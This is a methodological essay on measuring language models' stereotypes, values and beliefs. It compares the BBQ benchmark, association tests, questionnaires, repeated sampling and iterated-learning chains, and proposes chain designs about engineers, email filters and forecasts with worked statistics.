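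BBQ covers nine social dimensions. Cheng and colleagues could sort all the answers into these three kinds for six of these dimensions: age, disability, gender identity, race or ethnicity, religion, and sexual orientation. They read the probabilities of the three answer letters for each ambiguous question, then estimated one distribution for each model and dimension.

BBQ normally reports a single score, which is positive if the model favors stereotyped answers, negative if it favors counter-stereotyped ones, and near zero if it favors neither. The simplest version is the share of stereotyped answers minus the share of counter-stereotyped ones. Such a score combines how often the model guesses with how one-sided its guesses are. A model that rarely guesses but nearly always guesses the stereotyped answer can therefore score the same as one that guesses often and favors that answer only slightly.

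| | Stereotyped | Counter-stereotyped | Unknown | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model that usually guesses | 55% | 35% | 10% | 0.20 |
| Model that usually abstains | 25% | 5% | 70% | 0.20 |

The first model makes an unsupported guess 90 per cent of the time, and 61 per cent of those guesses follow the stereotype. The second guesses 30 per cent of the time, but 83 per cent of its guesses follow the stereotype. A developer would want to teach the first model to admit ignorance. The second already does so most of the time, but it has the stronger stereotype.

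Cheng and colleagues found such a pair within one model. Gemma 3 4B had similar positive scores for disability and religion. For disability, it gave little probability to "unknown" and a good deal to both other answers. For religion, it gave most of the probability to "unknown", and the rest leaned towards the stereotype. On age, Gemma 3 4B and Llama 3.2 3B both had high scores and rarely chose "unknown", but Gemma favoured the stereotyped answer over its opposite much more strongly. Gemma 3 1B often divided its probability about equally between the stereotyped and counter-stereotyped answers, and a score near zero would make such a model look fair even though it guesses instead of answering "unknown".

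These distinctions are useful, but they don't depend on the Bayesian model, because anyone who reports three shares instead of one score will see them. The model would contribute more if the prompts carried evidence. The disambiguated half of BBQ, which Cheng and colleagues left out, could test this because its text supplies the missing information. If the equation holds, the same *u* should explain the answers there once the evidence is added.

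The narrow 95 per cent intervals around their estimates also mean only that the experimenter knows the average well, not that one prior describes the model's answers to all the questions. Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions with two options, and gives the stereotyped answer a probability of 99 per cent on half of them and 1 per cent on the other half. The estimate is 50 per cent, with an interval from about 43 to 57, although the model strongly favoured one option on every question.

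Extreme answers also weigh heavily in an average of log-ratios. If the model gives the stereotyped answer a probability of 50 per cent on nine questions and 99.99 per cent on the tenth, averaging the log-ratios gives an estimate of 72 per cent, while the average probability is 55 per cent.

The three-way distribution also differs from the prior that a chain is meant to recover, because it combines the model's prior about people with its tendency to abstain, which post-training can change separately. Answering "unknown" is a decision not to guess, and a model could give that answer even if its prior about who lost a job through laziness favoured the stereotype. Comparing only the stereotyped and counter-stereotyped answers comes closer to measuring that prior. Answer probabilities make this comparison possible even for a model that almost always abstains. If the model gives "unknown" a probability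 of 98 per cent, the stereotyped answer 1.8 and its opposite 0.2, the ratio is nine to one, and an experimenter who could only count answers would need thousands of them to detect it.

Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that sorting answers into a few kinds may not be possible for other subjects and can hide finer differences. They also acknowledge that their experiments on real models cover only prompts without evidence. They suggest learning the evidence term from the prompts, which would be risky because a flexible enough evidence term could account for whatever the prior is supposed to explain. A chain avoids this problem when the experimenter has specified the likelihood.

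### Asking the same question many times

If a prompt contains no data, the posterior is the same as the prior. A model that draws its answers from the posterior is therefore drawing them from the prior, and 100 answers to one prompt could replace 100 chains.

Psychologists could not rely on asking a person the same question repeatedly, because someone who has just predicted that a man will live to 78 will remember that answer. A chain avoids this problem by changing the question in every round. A language model prompted in a new conversation each time has no access to its earlier answers, so this reason for using chains does not apply.

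In *Generative language models exhibit social identity biases*, Hu, Kyrychenko and colleagues (2024) had 77 models complete sentences from fixed prompts such as "We are". Nearly all the base models and some of the post-trained ones produced favorable sentences about the speaker's own group and unfavorable ones about other groups. Because the study asked only what models write after these prompts, sampling completions was enough to answer it, without any theory of priors.

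The wording of a direct question determines what it measures. An experimenter can have a model write 100 short scenes with a surgeon and count how many of the surgeons are women, or ask the model what percentage of surgeons are women. The second prompt may bring up a published statistic that plays no part when the model writes a scene. *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* (2023) made a similar comparison for language. It compared the probabilities that models gave to words and sentences with the models' judgments about them in response to three kinds of prompt, and concluded that the judgments could not replace the probability measurements.

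Repeated sampling fails if the model gives the same answer every time, as post-trained models often do. A chain can produce more varied answers because the program's random data change the prompts, but this variety need not reflect the model's prior. In the coffee example, the learner who always picks the likelier hypothesis answers "common" every time when given no data. In a chain with ten residents per round, the same learner answers "common" 76 per cent of the time, but a wide range of priors would lead to that figure.

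A chain can also enlarge an error. Suppose a certain share of the model's answers would have to change to match the correct distribution. Answers to a prompt without data are then off by that share, while answers at the end of a chain with ten residents per round can be off by more than three times as much. This comparison assumes that the model is equally accurate with and without data, and the case for using a chain depends on whether this is true.

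### Association tests

A direct question fails in a different way when the model has learned the right reply. Bai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations*, found that GPT-4 chose "not enough info" on 98 per cent of BBQ's ambiguous questions and showed little or no bias on two other benchmarks. They then gave it and seven other post-trained models a test modelled on the Implicit Association Test, in which people sort words by pressing keys and tend to be faster when a group shares a key with words that fit its stereotype.

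Models have no comparable reaction times, so Bai and colleagues gave them a list of words in random order and told them to write one of two names or group labels after each. In a test of gender and science, GPT-4 wrote "boy" after five of seven sciences and "girl" after five of seven arts subjects. The score is the share of "boy" labels that went to sciences plus the share of "girl" labels that went to arts subjects, minus one. This gives 5/7 + 5/7 − 1 = 0.43, on a scale from −1 to 1. In another test, GPT-4 wrote "white" after all eight pleasant words and "black" after all eight unpleasant ones, for a score of 1.

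Across the eight models, the scores showed a bias for 19 of the 21 stereotypes, and the bias was largest for race. No model refused the word lists, but the models refused in about 20 per cent of a second set of tests, which had them make decisions such as whether Julia or Ben should lead a workshop on weddings and which of them should lead one on management. The decisions also followed stereotypes, though less strongly. The bias was smaller when GPT-4 made the same kind of decision about one person at a time, answering yes or no.

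A model can score high even if its expectations are weak. If it associates "wedding" with Julia only slightly more than with Ben, and always writes the more likely name, it will write "Julia" every time. The model also writes the whole list in one reply, so after sorting a few words by a stereotype, it can continue the pattern. Asking about one word per prompt would prevent this, and measuring answer probabilities would show how strong each preference is.

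Bai and colleagues report that GPT-4's word scores predicted its decisions. Each one-point increase in the score multiplied the odds of a discriminatory decision by about 2.7, which would raise a 50 per cent chance to 73 per cent. However, GPT-4 did both tasks in the same prompt, and its word list was already in the context when it made the decision, so the result may partly reflect consistency within a conversation. Bai and colleagues also point out that a model must have learned stereotypes to detect them, so having no associations at all would not be desirable.

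In newer models, the result depends on how they answer. Apsel and Jones (2026), in *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models*, repeated the word test on 15 of the stereotypes, with and without written reasoning before the answer.

| Models | Score without reasoning | Score with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 and o3 | 0.41 | 0.13 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.59 | 0.18 |
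| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.52 | 0.49 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.46 | 0.46 |

The OpenAI figures come from two different models, but Claude's come from one model with reasoning switched off and on. Reasoning did not reduce the associations of words such as "cause", which is neutral but mostly appears near bad things. Apsel and Jones infer that the reduction is specific to social stereotypes. Among these, it was largest for race and guilt, which is easy to recognise as a harmful stereotype, and absent for skin tone, where "dark" and "light" have other meanings. A model that recognises the test can correct its answers, and it could do the same in every round of a chain.

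*Explicit vs. Implicit* (2025) compares an association test with a direct question about the same social groups in the same model. It first measures the model's associations and then asks the model to reflect on them. This is the right kind of comparison, though it does not include a chain.

### Questionnaires on moral values

Researchers also give models the questionnaires that psychologists use to measure values. Kirgis (2025), in *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models*, gave 21 models 116 short descriptions of bad behaviour, each of which violates one moral principle or merely a social norm. The principles come from moral foundations theory, according to which people disagree about morality because they weigh care, fairness, loyalty, authority, sanctity and liberty differently. In one description, an employee violates loyalty by joking with competitors about how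 badly the company did last year. The models rated each act from 0, "not at all wrong", to 4, "extremely wrong".

The models on average judged violations of care, fairness and liberty more severely than a representative sample of Americans did, and violations of loyalty, authority and sanctity less severely. The gap was largest for loyalty. For almost all providers, larger and more capable models were further from the human average. Kirgis suggests that loyalty often conflicts with honesty, which developers train for, but notes that the study cannot show which stage of training produced the differences.

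The questionnaire takes one prompt per item if the provider reveals answer probabilities. Kirgis could get them only for xAI's models and for OpenAI's models without reasoning, and averaged ten answers per item for the rest. Ten answers give a reasonable estimate of the average but a poor estimate of the spread, especially if the model repeats itself.

These ratings are not a prior in the sense used in the proof, because no data could confirm or refute a judgment of how wrong something is, whereas a man's death settles his lifespan. A questionnaire is the natural way to record a model's moral judgments, but the answers may not reveal anything stable. Kirgis cites Nunes and colleagues (2024), who found that models' answers to two questionnaires on moral foundations were inconsistent. In *Large language model psychometrics*, a review of psychological tests on models, Ye, Jin and colleagues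 (2025) warn that the test items may have appeared in a model's training text, and that the answers change with the prompt.

### When a chain earns its cost

Not having access to a model's answer probabilities doesn't by itself justify using a chain, because they can be estimated by repeating the same prompt and counting the answers. Counting 100 answers estimates any answer's share to within about ten percentage points. This takes 100 prompts, compared with 1,200 for 100 chains of twelve rounds. Counting is also the practical choice for models that reason in writing, because the probability of the final answer depends on the reasoning before it.

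When the probabilities are available and few different data can occur, an experimenter can calculate the end of a chain without running it. In the coin chain, GPT-4 could see anything from 0 to 10 heads. With an open model, eleven prompts would be enough to read the probability of every prediction after every possible result. The likelihood gives the probability that each prediction leads to each result, so the chance of moving from one prediction *h* to another *h′* is

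Σ_d P(*d* | *h*) P(*h′* | *d*),

summed over the eleven results. The stationary distribution follows from these numbers, just as 80 per cent follows from 0.822 and 0.713 in the coffee example.

The calculation also checks whether the model has a single prior, which a finished chain does not. Subtracting the known evidence from the log-ratios after each of the eleven results should leave the same *u* every time. If the values differ, the model has no single prior, and the chain would have settled on a compromise between them. This check would expose false priors like the one from Cui and Yu's GPT-4o chain, which ended at all heads because the model avoided predicting zero heads.

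A chain is easier to justify when the model refuses the direct question or answers it with a stock phrase. The standard example is GPT-4, which apologized when asked directly about the future. But the chain that got dates from it also told it to reply with only a number, so a fair comparison would give the direct question the same instruction. An association test can also get around a refusal, with less effort, if only the direction of a bias matters and not its size.

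A chain is most useful when there are too many hypotheses to list. The method of Cheng and colleagues requires a probability for every possible answer, which is easy to get when there are three or 26 answers. This is infeasible for the 11-token sentences in BERT's chain, because a vocabulary of 30,000 tokens allows more than 10⁴⁹ of them. Even then, a chain is necessary only if the model cannot generate a whole item directly. GPT-4 can write a sentence from left to right, so it is simpler to sample sentences from it. A chain helps with objects that a model judges or completes better than it describes, such as colours or faces.

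Repeating a single prompt is therefore enough for most questions about what a model tends to write or choose, as long as the model doesn't refuse to answer and its answers vary. It is also enough for many retelling experiments, because most of the change in ChatGPT's stories happened in the first summary.

Very few studies have compared these methods on the same model and question. Zhu and colleagues compared them on the colours that GPT-4 associates with six objects. One of the two chains came closest to people's colours for five of the objects, but a method that measured GPT-4's associations accurately could still do worse on this comparison if those associations differ from people's. In the small test with cake baking times, the chain and the direct question gave different distributions for GPT-4o, and nobody checked which distribution predicted the model's other answers.

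No published study appears to have measured one model's priors with a chain, a repeated question and answer probabilities, and then tested all three methods on new questions. The cipher task would suit such a comparison. With an open model such as Llama 3.2 3B, a researcher could read the answer probabilities for random strings, ask the model repeatedly which shift people use, and run a chain by encrypting a few letters of English with the shift the model last named. Each method would give a distribution over the same 26 shifts, and the best method would be the one that most accurately predicts how the model deciphers longer texts.

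## How to design a chain that measures stereotypes, values or beliefs

No one appears to have published a chain of numerical estimates that measures a language model's occupational stereotypes or moral trade-offs, but the chains on coin flips, dates and generosity contain most of the parts needed for one. The three designs proposed below, about engineers, email filters and forecasts, combine these parts. Their figures were calculated without running a language model.

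### The engineer chain

In each round, the model reads that *k* of 10 engineers, picked at random at one firm, are women. It then estimates how many of 100 engineers at a similar firm are women. The hypothesis *h* is the share of women among a firm's engineers, from 0 to 1. If the model answers 30, the program makes each of ten new engineers a woman with a probability of 0.3, counts the women, and puts that number into the next prompt. The likelihood is therefore the binomial distribution,

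P(*k* | *h*) = C(10, *k*) *h*ᵏ (1 − *h*)¹⁰⁻ᵏ,

where C(10, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* people out of ten. This is Zhu and Griffiths' coin chain with engineers in place of flips.

The prompt has to describe the ten engineers as a random sample. Otherwise the model might assume that the firm made the news for its unusual staff, and discount the number. It matters less whether the model assumes that similar firms have exactly the same share of women. If it assumes they differ, ten engineers at one firm are weaker evidence about the next, so the model relies more on its prior. The chain then settles faster, but on the same distribution.

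The weakest assumption is that the model answers with a random draw from its posterior. For a particular prior, it is easy to calculate what happens if this assumption fails.

### What the chain should produce

Suppose the model's prior over the share of engineers who are women is Beta(2, 6), which peaks at one sixth and has a long tail towards higher values. Its mean is 2/(2 + 6), or 0.25. A learner with this prior behaves as if it had already seen two female and six male engineers. After reading about *k* women and 10 − *k* men, its posterior is Beta(2 + *k*, 16 − *k*), with a mean of (2 + *k*)/18.

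If the last answer was *h*, the next prompt contains 10*h* women on average, so the next answer is on average

(2 + 10*h*)/18 = 0.25 + (10/18)(*h* − 0.25).

After each round, the distance from 0.25 is therefore 10/18, or 56 per cent, of what it was before. The table shows the average answers of chains that start with the two most extreme prompts.

| Answer | Chains that start with 0 women in 10 | Chains that start with 10 women in 10 |
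|---|---|---|
| First | 11.1% | 66.7% |
| Second | 17.3% | 48.1% |
| Third | 20.7% | 37.9% |
| Fifth | 23.7% | 29.0% |
| Eighth | 24.8% | 25.7% |

The spread depends on how the model answers. The variance of Beta(2, 6) is 2 × 6/(8² × 9) = 0.0208, which gives a standard deviation of 0.144. To check that a chain of posterior draws keeps this variance, call the variance of the current answers *V*. The number of women in the next prompt varies both because the answers vary and because the program draws at random, and its variance is

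10(0.25 × 0.75 − *V*) + 100*V* = 1.875 + 90*V*.

With *V* at 0.0208, this comes to 3.75. Dividing by 18² gives the variance of the posterior means, 0.0116. A random draw from each posterior adds 0.0093 on average, so the total variance is again 0.0208, the same as *V*.

A model that reports the posterior mean leaves out the second part. The chain's variance *V* then settles where *V* = (1.875 + 90*V*)/324, so *V* is 1.875/234, or 0.0080, and the standard deviation is 0.090. If the model instead reports the most probable share, (1 + *k*)/16, the chain's average is wrong too.

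| How the model answers | Average of the final answers | Standard deviation | Distance left after each round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draws from the posterior | 25% | 14 points | 56% |
| Reports the posterior mean | 25% | 9 points | 56% |
| Names the most probable share | 17% | 9 points | 63% |

The last row could easily mislead an experimenter. In recent annual figures from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, women were also 17 per cent of workers in architecture and engineering (613,000 of 3,552,000). The model would therefore appear to have learned the official figure, although its prior has a mean of 25 per cent.

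Sending the same prompt many times helps to show whether a model draws its answers from the posterior, reports the posterior mean or reports the most probable share. For a firm with 3 women among 10 engineers, answers drawn from the posterior average 28%, with a standard deviation of 10 points. A model that reports the mean gives 28% every time, and one that reports the most probable share gives 25% every time. A second test is to change the number of engineers in the prompt. If the model reports the mean, the final answers have a standard deviation of 6 points with two engineers per round and 10 points with forty. If it draws from the posterior, the standard deviation is 14 points in both cases.

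### Controls

The table lists the controls that the engineer chain needs and who has used something similar.

| Control | In the engineer chain | Earlier use |
|---|---|---|
| Widely spaced seeds | Start from 0, 2, 5, 8 and 10 women | Cui and Yu started from every possible number of heads |
| Many chains | 20 chains from each seed, 30 rounds each | Zhu and Griffiths ran 100 chains of 12 rounds |
| Convergence diagnostic | Compare the variation between chains with the variation within them | Yan and colleagues |
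| Reworded cover stories | Change the setting, the group and the trait | Zhu and Griffiths, for causes |
| Planted prior | Put a known distribution into the prompt and see whether the chain recovers it | Cheng and colleagues, on artificial data without a language model |
| Check against repeated frequencies | See whether 9 women in 10 leads to an answer of 90 | Cui and Yu, by varying the seeds |
| Fresh judgments | Predict answers to new questions outside the chain | Zhu and Griffiths, for causes; Yan and colleagues, for generosity |

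With 100 chains, an experimenter who used only the last answer from each chain could estimate the average to within about 2.8 percentage points. Discarding the first ten rounds and keeping the other twenty gives a more precise estimate. Successive answers resemble each other, so these 2,000 answers give only about as much information as 570 independent ones (2,000 × 8/28), but that is enough to estimate the average to within 1.2 points. The whole run takes 3,000 prompts.

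The usual diagnostic, R-hat, is close to 1 when chains from different seeds vary around a common average, but it can miss differences in the shape of their distributions. Perez and colleagues compared rounds of their rewriting chains with the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between two distributions and so is sensitive to changes in spread as well as in the average. In the engineer chain, this test could compare the answers from round 15 with those from round 30.

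Rewording matters because small changes in context can remove an effect. In *Failure of contextual invariance in large language models* (2026), models chose a gendered pronoun for a person in a given role. Their choices correlated with cultural gender stereotypes, but the correlation disappeared when the text included surrounding discourse that gave no information about that person's gender. Researchers should therefore also run an engineer chain with a university course or a conference in place of the firm.

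Two further versions test whether the answers depend on the question being about women. If the average is 25 for women, it should be 75 when the prompt asks for the number of men, and much lower than 25 when it asks how many engineers are left-handed. If the average is 25 whatever the prompt asks about, the chain has measured a preference for certain numbers. Mixing these questions with those about women also makes the prompts less recognizable as a test of bias.

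To plant a prior, the experimenter invents an occupation, so that the model has few expectations of its own, and lists the share of women at 40 earlier firms. The shares centre on 30 per cent in one version and 70 per cent in another. The chain should recover both the centre and the spread of each list. If it gets the centre right but the spread too small, the model is probably giving a best estimate each time. If it misses both, the model may not have used the list, so the experimenter should first ask the model to predict the share at the next firm. Success would show that the model can use expectations supplied in the prompt, but it might handle those from its training differently.

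A single prompt can hint at whether the model merely repeats the share it is shown, as GPT-4o mini seemed to do with coin flips. If the prompt describes a sample of 9 women in 10 people, a model that repeats the share answers 90%, whereas a learner with the Beta(2, 6) prior answers 61% on average.

New questions are the strongest test, provided that the candidate priors predict different answers. The table gives the average answers expected under each.

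| Women at the first firm | Prior from the chain, Beta(2, 6) | Uniform prior | Repeating the share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 of 4 | 50 | 83 | 100 |
| 10 of 20 | 43 | 50 | 50 |
| 30 of 40 | 67 | 74 | 75 |

A small sample far from the prior separates the candidates best. Zhu and Griffiths used samples of 8 to 32 DNA fragments, which reduced the prior's influence. This may be one reason why the prior they recovered for causes that produce an effect performed only slightly better than a uniform prior.

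### Values: an acceptable trade-off

A chain that measures values needs a hypothesis that data can support or undermine, such as the limit behind a series of past decisions. Suppose a company's committee decides which email filters to approve, and every filter blocks some genuine emails. The hypothesis is the largest number of blocked genuine emails, from 0 to 100, that the committee will accept for every 100 fraudulent emails stopped.

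In each round, the program shows the model three decisions by a committee that reviews email filters. For example, the committee approved a filter that blocks 12 genuine emails and rejected filters that block 35 and 70. The model then estimates the highest number of genuine emails a filter can block and still be approved. If the estimate is 20, the program draws three new numbers of blocked emails at random between 0 and 100, approves the filters that block 20 or fewer, and shows these decisions in the next round.

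The committee makes no mistakes, so the likelihood of its decisions on the three filters is 1 if the limit fits all three decisions and 0 otherwise. The posterior is therefore the prior restricted to limits from 12 to 34, and an answer outside that range, such as 50, would show that the model had not followed the likelihood. The prompt has to say that the supplier offers filters at random. If the model assumes that suppliers aim for the committee's limit, the offers themselves will also affect its estimate.

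The weakest assumption is that the model's expectations about a committee reveal its own values. A model might expect committees to be careless but disapprove of their carelessness. Asking where the limit *should* be doesn't solve this, because past decisions are then evidence only to the extent that the model trusts the committee. The experimenter doesn't know how much the model trusts it, and so no longer knows the likelihood.

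A separate test could have the model approve or reject filters itself. Suppose the chain's limits have a median of 20 genuine emails blocked. If the model shares the values it expects the committee to have, and draws its decisions at random, it should approve a filter that blocks 20 genuine emails about half the time over many prompts.

A choice chain comes closer to measuring the model's own values because it needs no committee. Zhu and colleagues used one for gambles. In a chain about email filters, the model would choose between two filters that each stop some fraud and block some genuine emails, and a program would replace the one the model rejected. The committee chain is better for finding out what the model would expect of a bank or a hospital.

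### Beliefs: a probability or a date

The engineer design can also measure beliefs about a probability, with only a change of subject. The model reads that *k* of 10 drugs that entered final trials won approval, and estimates how many of 100 similar drugs will. The hypothesis is the approval rate, and the likelihood is again binomial. The weakest assumption is that the model considers the drugs comparable. The design doesn't work for an event that can happen only once, such as the first colony on Mars, because there are no earlier cases to report.

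A chain about the date of such an event could use forecasts with a known error instead of the earlier stage in Zhu and Griffiths' chains, because a model can simply add a fixed number of years to that stage. The hypothesis is the number of years until the event. In each round, the model reads one forecast from a person whose past forecasts were typically wrong by a factor of two in either direction. If the model answers 20 years, the program draws a new forecast around 20, usually between 10 and 40. Every forecast stays in the future because the error multiplies or divides the number of years.

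On a logarithmic scale, this is Xu and Griffiths' model of noisy widths, except that the experimenter records the hypotheses, whose distribution converges to the prior itself. If the forecasters' typical error and the spread of the model's prior are both a factor of two, each round halves the distance from the prior's centre. If the forecasters are typically wrong by a factor of four, each round reduces that distance to a fifth. The final distribution should be the same in both cases.

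If a model simply copied the forecast, its answers would instead drift without settling. After twelve new forecasts, they would typically differ from the seed by a factor of 11, so a chain that began at 10 years could easily be at one year or at 110. With the less accurate forecasters, the typical factor would be above 100.

The weakest assumption here is that the model weights the forecaster according to the stated track record. Nobody has a record of predicting superhuman AI, so the model may give the forecaster more or less weight than the prompt implies. If it does, the two error sizes will generally lead to different final distributions.

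A question that asks only for a number of years also rules out the answer "never". If the model gives "never" a probability of 30 per cent, the chain can recover only the remaining 70 per cent of its prior. To include "never", the program needs a rule for what forecasters say when an event will never happen. For instance, eight in ten might say "never" in that case, compared with one in ten when the event will happen.

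### Accurate knowledge or stereotype

If the engineer chain passes every control and settles at 17 per cent women, the model may simply know how many engineers are women. This match covers only the average. Checking the spread would require data on individual firms, because a national statistic doesn't show how much firms differ. The average also depends on which occupations are included. The 17 per cent figure includes architects and others, while van der Linden, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *Generating the Modal Worker*, took a figure of 15 per cent for engineers from the 2023 statistics.

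Testing only one occupation also reveals little about the pattern of a model's errors. The same researchers distinguish a shift, in which a model moves one group up or down in every occupation, from exaggeration, in which it makes existing differences larger. The first column of the table below has 2025 figures from the Bureau of Labor Statistics, and the other two have estimates from hypothetical models.

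| Occupation | Women in 2025 | Shift: odds of a woman three times as high | Exaggeration: odds raised to the power 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carpenters | 3.1% | 9% | 0.6% |
| Chefs and head cooks | 26.4% | 52% | 18% |
| Secretaries | 91.9% | 97% | 97% |

An experimenter could tell these two models apart with a chain about chefs but not with one about secretaries. Experimenters should therefore run the chain on perhaps 15 occupations and compare the full set of results with the labour statistics.

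Studies without chains have found large departures from these statistics. Van der Linden and colleagues asked four models for profiles of workers in 41 occupations. Women made up 78 per cent of the engineers that Gemini 2.5 described. Women were 23 per cent of actual chefs in the 2023 figures, but 59 to 100 per cent of the chefs in the profiles, depending on the model.

These percentages are not estimates of how many engineers or chefs are women. For the typical occupation, DeepSeek V3.1 and Mistral-medium each gave every profile the same gender, so a slight lean towards one gender can produce profiles that are all of that gender. Writing a profile also involves choosing whom to portray, and developers may have trained a model to portray more women. If Gemini's engineer chain gave 17 per cent women and its profiles still gave 78 per cent, Gemini would probably have learned the statistic but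 depart from it when generating profiles.

Post-training seems to affect such portrayals. Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak (2026), in *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle*, had four successive versions of OLMo 3 write stories about workers in 15 occupations without specifying their gender. The odds of a female character were 2.3 times the base model's after training on example replies, 2.8 times after training on preferences and 3.1 times after reinforcement learning. The final model wrote workers as women more often than labour statistics would suggest in all but the most male-dominated occupations. But the stereotypes persisted, with carpenters still far less likely than secretaries to be women.

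The example replies mostly associate these occupations with men, so they do not explain the increase. The prompt may have contributed to the high share of women, since it included an instruction to fill in missing details, with gender as an example. Running an engineer chain on the same four versions would show whether post-training also changed the shares the model expects, or only the people it writes about.

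Van der Linden and colleagues and Gadhia and colleagues treat the labour statistics as a reference point, not a target. A model can treat people unfairly even if it matches the statistics, and a mismatch need not harm anyone. Judging whether an expectation is a stereotype or does harm requires other standards.

People's beliefs are one such standard. *More Women, Same Stereotypes* (2025) compared the characters in generated stories about 106 occupations with labour statistics and with people's ratings of how male or female each occupation seems. The engineer chain could use the same two standards, focusing on occupations where they differ. If the recovered shares follow the ratings in those occupations, the model has probably absorbed a stereotype. *Failure of contextual invariance in large language models* gives some reason to expect this, citing an earlier finding that models' gender biases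 correlate more closely with measures of social bias than with labour statistics.

Harm depends more on how a model treats individuals. The share of women among engineers has no bearing on which of two applicants with the same record is better. A second chain could measure expectations about competence directly. The model would read that *k* of 10 designs by female engineers passed a safety inspection and estimate how many of 100 would pass. A parallel chain would use the same prompt about male engineers. The averages of the two chains should be equal unless there is evidence of a real difference between the groups. As in other comparisons between prompts, the difference between the averages would be more reliable than either average.

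Even a clear difference would need to be confirmed by a test outside the chain. *Comparing Implicit and Explicit Language Attitudes toward the Dutch multiethnolect Straattaal* (2026), which used direct and indirect questions to study how people and models judge a variety of Dutch, warns that an indirect task can reveal an association without providing evidence of an implicit attitude. In the engineer example, the experimenter could have the model grade identical designs under female and male names. If the chains differ by ten points but the grades do not differ, the model has an expectation about groups that does not affect its grading. If the designs also get lower grades under female names, the model treats individuals unfairly, even if its estimate of the share of women in engineering is accurate.
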